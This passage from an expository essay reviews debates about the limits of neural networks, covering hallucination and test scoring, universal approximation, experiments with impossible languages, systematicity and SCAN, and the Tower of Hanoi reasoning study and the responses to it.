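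Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still invent answers because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so for a model that is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 for answering and 0 for declining.

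Other errors disappear when the system changes. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, an older design that chooses each word from the previous two. It cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of …" and "He lost it and was completely out of …" correctly, because the last two words are the same, so it must be wrong at least half the time on these prompts. A transformer can also use the first word. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

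The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they classify "I don't know" differently. Under the formal definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, it is a wrong answer whenever *f* gives some other answer, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Users would probably agree that it is valid, but a model that declined nearly every question would be useless. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones.

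The word "hallucination" can also mislead by covering true statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework in an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala contains no notion of truth apart from the source documents. If the documents are Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even a correct new theorem. A proof that models must hallucinate in this sense shows that they will produce statements their sources don't contain, but not how many of those statements are false.

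### What a network could do and what it learns

People make the opposite mistake with a theorem about what networks can do. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and his colleagues, proved versions of the *universal approximation theorem*. Consider a network with one layer of *m* units between input and output:

*N*(*x*) = *a*₁*σ*(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *aₘσ*(*wₘ*·*x* + *bₘ*)

Here *σ* is a fixed curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the other letters are adjustable numbers. For any continuous function *f* on a bounded range that includes its endpoints, and any margin *ε* > 0, some network of this form stays within *ε* of *f* over the whole range.

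In a network with a single input, one unit's output can rise steeply when the input reaches 0.3, and another's when it reaches 0.4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a block between 0.3 and 0.4. Enough narrow blocks of the right heights form a bar chart that follows any continuous curve.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so it does not follow that a network can learn anything. It also does not limit how many units the network needs. With ten blocks for each input, the bar-chart method needs 100 blocks for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, although other methods need far fewer for many functions. Training may not find the weights, as Landgrebe and Smith object, and the examples may not contain enough information to determine them. The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the range, so a network that matches a curve between 0 and 1 may give any output at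 2.

He and colleagues found clear cases of this gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. For one kind of rearrangement, a shallow circuit can give the right answer every time, so the theorem about single passes does not rule out success. Yet small transformers trained without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right for lists of 128, because training did not find the circuit. In another experiment, they trained transformers on the five-object task to write down only every *k*th arrangement. Accuracy was no better than guessing whenever *k* was more than 1. A four-layer network should easily have been able to combine two or three shuffles in one pass, since similar networks had tracked about 30.

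Guerzhoy suggests why critics may underestimate neural networks. Early in training, a network behaves much like a simpler model, such as one that picks each word from the few before it. This resemblance fades with more training and data. A critic who judges the design by an undertrained network may conclude that the design cannot represent something that the network has only failed to learn.

Proofs about learning have to describe the training as well as the network. For example, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding a transformer only for its final answer can lead it to reason in steps, but only with the right data.

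## What happened when claims of principle were put to experiment?

Researchers can find out which languages a neural network learns easily by training it on several and comparing the results, though no theorem settles the question. They have done this to test a claim Noam Chomsky made about language models, and have run similar tests of an older argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Researchers at Apple instead started with an experiment on puzzles and suggested from its results that reasoning models may face a fundamental limit.

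### Languages that nobody could learn

Chomsky has long argued that children learn to speak so quickly because they are born with a *universal grammar*, which restricts the languages they can learn. For example, the rules of real languages apply to phrases, not word positions. To turn "The boy who is late is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule that always moved the third word would be easy to state, but linguists know of no language with such a rule.

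In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull used this idea against ChatGPT in the *New York Times*. Their argument was roughly as follows:

1. People can learn only languages that fit universal grammar.
2. Language models are by design unlimited in what they can learn, so they learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones.
3. So a model's success with English tells us nothing about human language.

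Chomsky said elsewhere that this feature of the models "can't be modified". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, found that Chomsky and his allies cited only one experiment to support the second premise. In that experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) trained an older kind of network on altered text, including partly reversed sentences, and it still learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

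Kallini and colleagues tested the premise by altering English text in three ways:

- *Shuffles* reorder the tokens. In one language every sentence gets a new random order. In others the order depends on the sentence's length, or the rule shuffles tokens only within windows of three, five or ten.
- *Reversals* turn round the whole sentence, or only the part after a marker placed at random.
- *Hops* remove the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural, and put a marker four tokens or four words later. To predict the marker, a model has to count.

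They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting points. They also trained it on control texts that were plain English or close to it. Then they measured how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the *surprisal* of that token is −log₂ *p* bits, and

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

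A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better.

The controls had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length and then by shuffles within windows, which were easier when the windows were smaller. Reversed sentences came much closer to their control, and the hops differed only minimally from theirs, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the hopping markers separately. The models predicted a marker better when it came straight after the verb than when they had to count four places, but they did learn to count.

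The random shuffles are a weak test of Chomsky's claim. Ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them at random can add as much as log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits, of surprisal that no learner could remove. The shuffles that depend only on sentence length are a better test, because anyone who knows the rule can undo them. GPT-2 predicted those sentences less well than English, whereas a perfect learner would predict both equally well.

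Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that a language with a different arbitrary word order for every sentence length is really many languages, so any theory would predict that it is harder to learn. They gave more weight to the cases where the difference in difficulty was small, arguing that GPT-2 is not an adequate model of how people learn if it learns some impossible languages almost as easily as English.

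Two studies with more languages then gave conflicting results. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained the same type of model on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate the real languages as a group from the altered ones, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had a higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three.

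Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language did better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27 on average. Real languages usually beat the versions with neighbouring tokens swapped, but seven of the nine did not beat their full reversals.

Ziv and colleagues split the text into tokens differently and used other training settings, and they accept that these differences might explain the conflict. They reply that if learning curves explained which languages exist, the result should not depend on such details. This is a good objection to using perplexity to sort possible languages from impossible ones. But it doesn't support Chomsky's premise, because a property that models have by design should not depend on training settings either. In *Large Language Models and Impossible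 Language Acquisition* (2026), prediction error was again much lower for natural language (0.83) than for reversed sentences (1.81), but this study trained only one model on each language.

The experiments refute the claim that language models learn every impossible language as easily as a real one. They do not show that the models share children's biases. All of the studies used small models of a 2019 design. No one has made the full comparison with people, because it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible language, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*. The premise that people could not learn these languages comes from linguistic theory and from the absence of certain patterns in known languages.

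Both sides now make more modest claims. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that models "often" learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, whereas Chomsky and his co-authors had said they always do. Kallini and Potts acknowledge that an earlier paper by Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Roni Katzir reported more mixed results than their own work. They treat language models as instruments. A researcher could, for instance, weaken a model's memory for earlier words and see whether it then separates possible from impossible languages better. Kallini and Potts also welcome a criticism by the linguist Tim Hunter, who argued that the 2024 experiments had not compared rules about positions with rules about phrases. Hunter has proposed pairs of languages that differ in this respect, which would test universal grammar more directly.

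### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument of 1988 is about explaining thought, and it is easy to mistake for a prediction about what networks can do:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Human thought is *systematic* in this sense.
2. This is to be expected if minds build thoughts from symbols. A system that represents the first thought as *L*(*j*, *m*) already has the parts and the rule it needs for *L*(*m*, *j*).
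3. A neural network need not build its representations from parts, so it could represent one of these thoughts and not the other.
4. So the fact that minds are neural networks would not explain why they are systematic.

A programmer can also make a symbolic system unsystematic by adding a rule that the symbol *j* may appear only in first position. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that this takes an extra rule, whereas a network can be unsystematic without one. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically if it implemented a symbolic system.

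In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with actions, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the networks got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on commands that included "jump" only by itself but used the other verbs in many combinations. A person who learned the commands this way would know how to respond to "jump twice". The best network got only about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right.

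Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer could pass such tests after a different kind of training. They trained it on many small invented languages, hoping that it would learn how to learn a new one. In one language, "fep" might mean a red circle and "blicket" "repeat three times", so that "fep blicket" means three red circles. In each training item, the network saw some examples from a language and had to give the meaning of another phrase. On new languages of this kind, people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The method also removed nearly all the errors with "jump" in SCAN, though the network still failed on commands longer than those in its training. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

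Critics replied that training had already given the network much of the answer. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation languages repeated a combination of rules from training, with only the words and colours changed. The network was also unreliable on some of the test languages. It got only 41% of the answers right on the worst one, partly because it confused the words for "twice" and "three times".

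Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 new phrases in the type of language that Lake and Baroni had used to compare the network with people. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours, which should make no difference. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. For one phrase, its score rose from 46% to 64% when the same examples were shuffled.

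The network could also learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, the range it had met in training, but not once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network on a set of rules that never produced four circles, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. They did not test people on these new tasks, but it is hard to believe that someone who can repeat a colour three or five times could not repeat it four times.

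These failures come from one small network, which is a poor guide to current systems. So is GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. Current chat models easily tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Woydt and colleagues attribute part of the small network's weakness to having to answer at once, without checking a guessed rule against the examples. They see recent models that reason in steps as important progress on this problem.

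Even perfect scores on Lake and Baroni's tests would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, which was about why minds are systematic. The tests showed only how a network behaved. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A machine that stores a list of the four handles the language perfectly, but the list does not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

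Evidence could still count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Woydt and colleagues point out that contradicting it would take a training method that reliably produced systematic networks, since a single such network would not be enough. Systematic thought would then be explained by how minds learn, without assuming that they start with symbols. The 2023 method doesn't yet provide that explanation, because its results depend too much on exactly which rules appear in training.

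### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The Apple team wanted puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, and their best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first moves the *n* − 1 disks above it out of the way, and afterwards moves them back on top. The smallest number of moves is therefore

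*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The team analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size and let most models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even if it was longer than necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks nearly every time. The models' accuracy fell sharply from seven or eight disks, and with a few more they solved none. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight disks and in almost none with nine. As the models neared the sizes they could not solve, they also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

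The success rate can fall sharply without any barrier, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and small errors add up, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each move right would succeed about 73% of the time with five disks (0.99³¹) and only about 8% of the time with eight (0.99²⁵⁵). But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, since Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

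Critics objected that the models had no room to write out the answers to the largest puzzles. At ten tokens a move, the 8,191 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models had to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and the models used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also argues that a long solution need not be hard. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and making the only other legal move in between.

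Critics also pointed out that the first version of the study had counted unsolvable cases of a puzzle called River Crossing as failures by the models. In the puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent without their own agent there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but defended their other results. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the models usually made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255, long before they could reach the limit on output length. They also began to fail at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. So the length limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not why the collapse began on smaller ones.

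Shojaee and colleagues were not impressed by the programs either. Standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi probably appear in the training data, so a model might reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. They compared this to a student using software in a mathematics exam. The objection is fair, but writing out 255 moves is also a poor test of understanding, because someone who understands the puzzle perfectly could still lose their place. The team's stronger evidence comes from a less familiar puzzle with checkers, where the models again did no better when given the procedure.

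Later results support parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models still failed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi even when they could work in stages, but that they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable puzzles. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted seven disks without a chain of thought. It made 22 correct moves, then broke the rules by putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and later wrote that it had finished.

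In November 2025, however, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the procedure, asked for one move at a time along with the new position of the disks, and took votes among repeated answers to catch errors. An ordinary program passed the winning answer on to the next request. The result shows that a system built around a language model can carry out a very long procedure, but not that a model could do the whole job in one answer.

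The Apple experiment still shows that several models of early 2025 were unreliable at writing out long solutions without help, and Shojaee and colleagues can reasonably ask whether a model that makes such mistakes will use tools well. But their evidence for a fundamental barrier is weak. They suspect that the models did so badly at River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web, in which case more training examples might fix the problem. The revised paper covers fewer puzzles but keeps the remark about fundamental barriers.

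### Revising a claim after a test

Revising a claim after an unwelcome result can be legitimate. When astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus was off its predicted path, some kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Popper accepted revisions of this kind because they make a theory easier to test, and rejected those that only protect it.

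By this standard, Hunter's revision is a good one, because researchers can test his pairs of languages. The claim that models *often* learn impossible languages easily is harder to test until someone specifies which languages it covers. Guerzhoy warns that a theory with too much nuance can become too flexible to refute, even when its implications are wrong. The claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier would be easier to test if it included a prediction that no model would solve a specific unfamiliar puzzle, at a given size, without tools by a given date.
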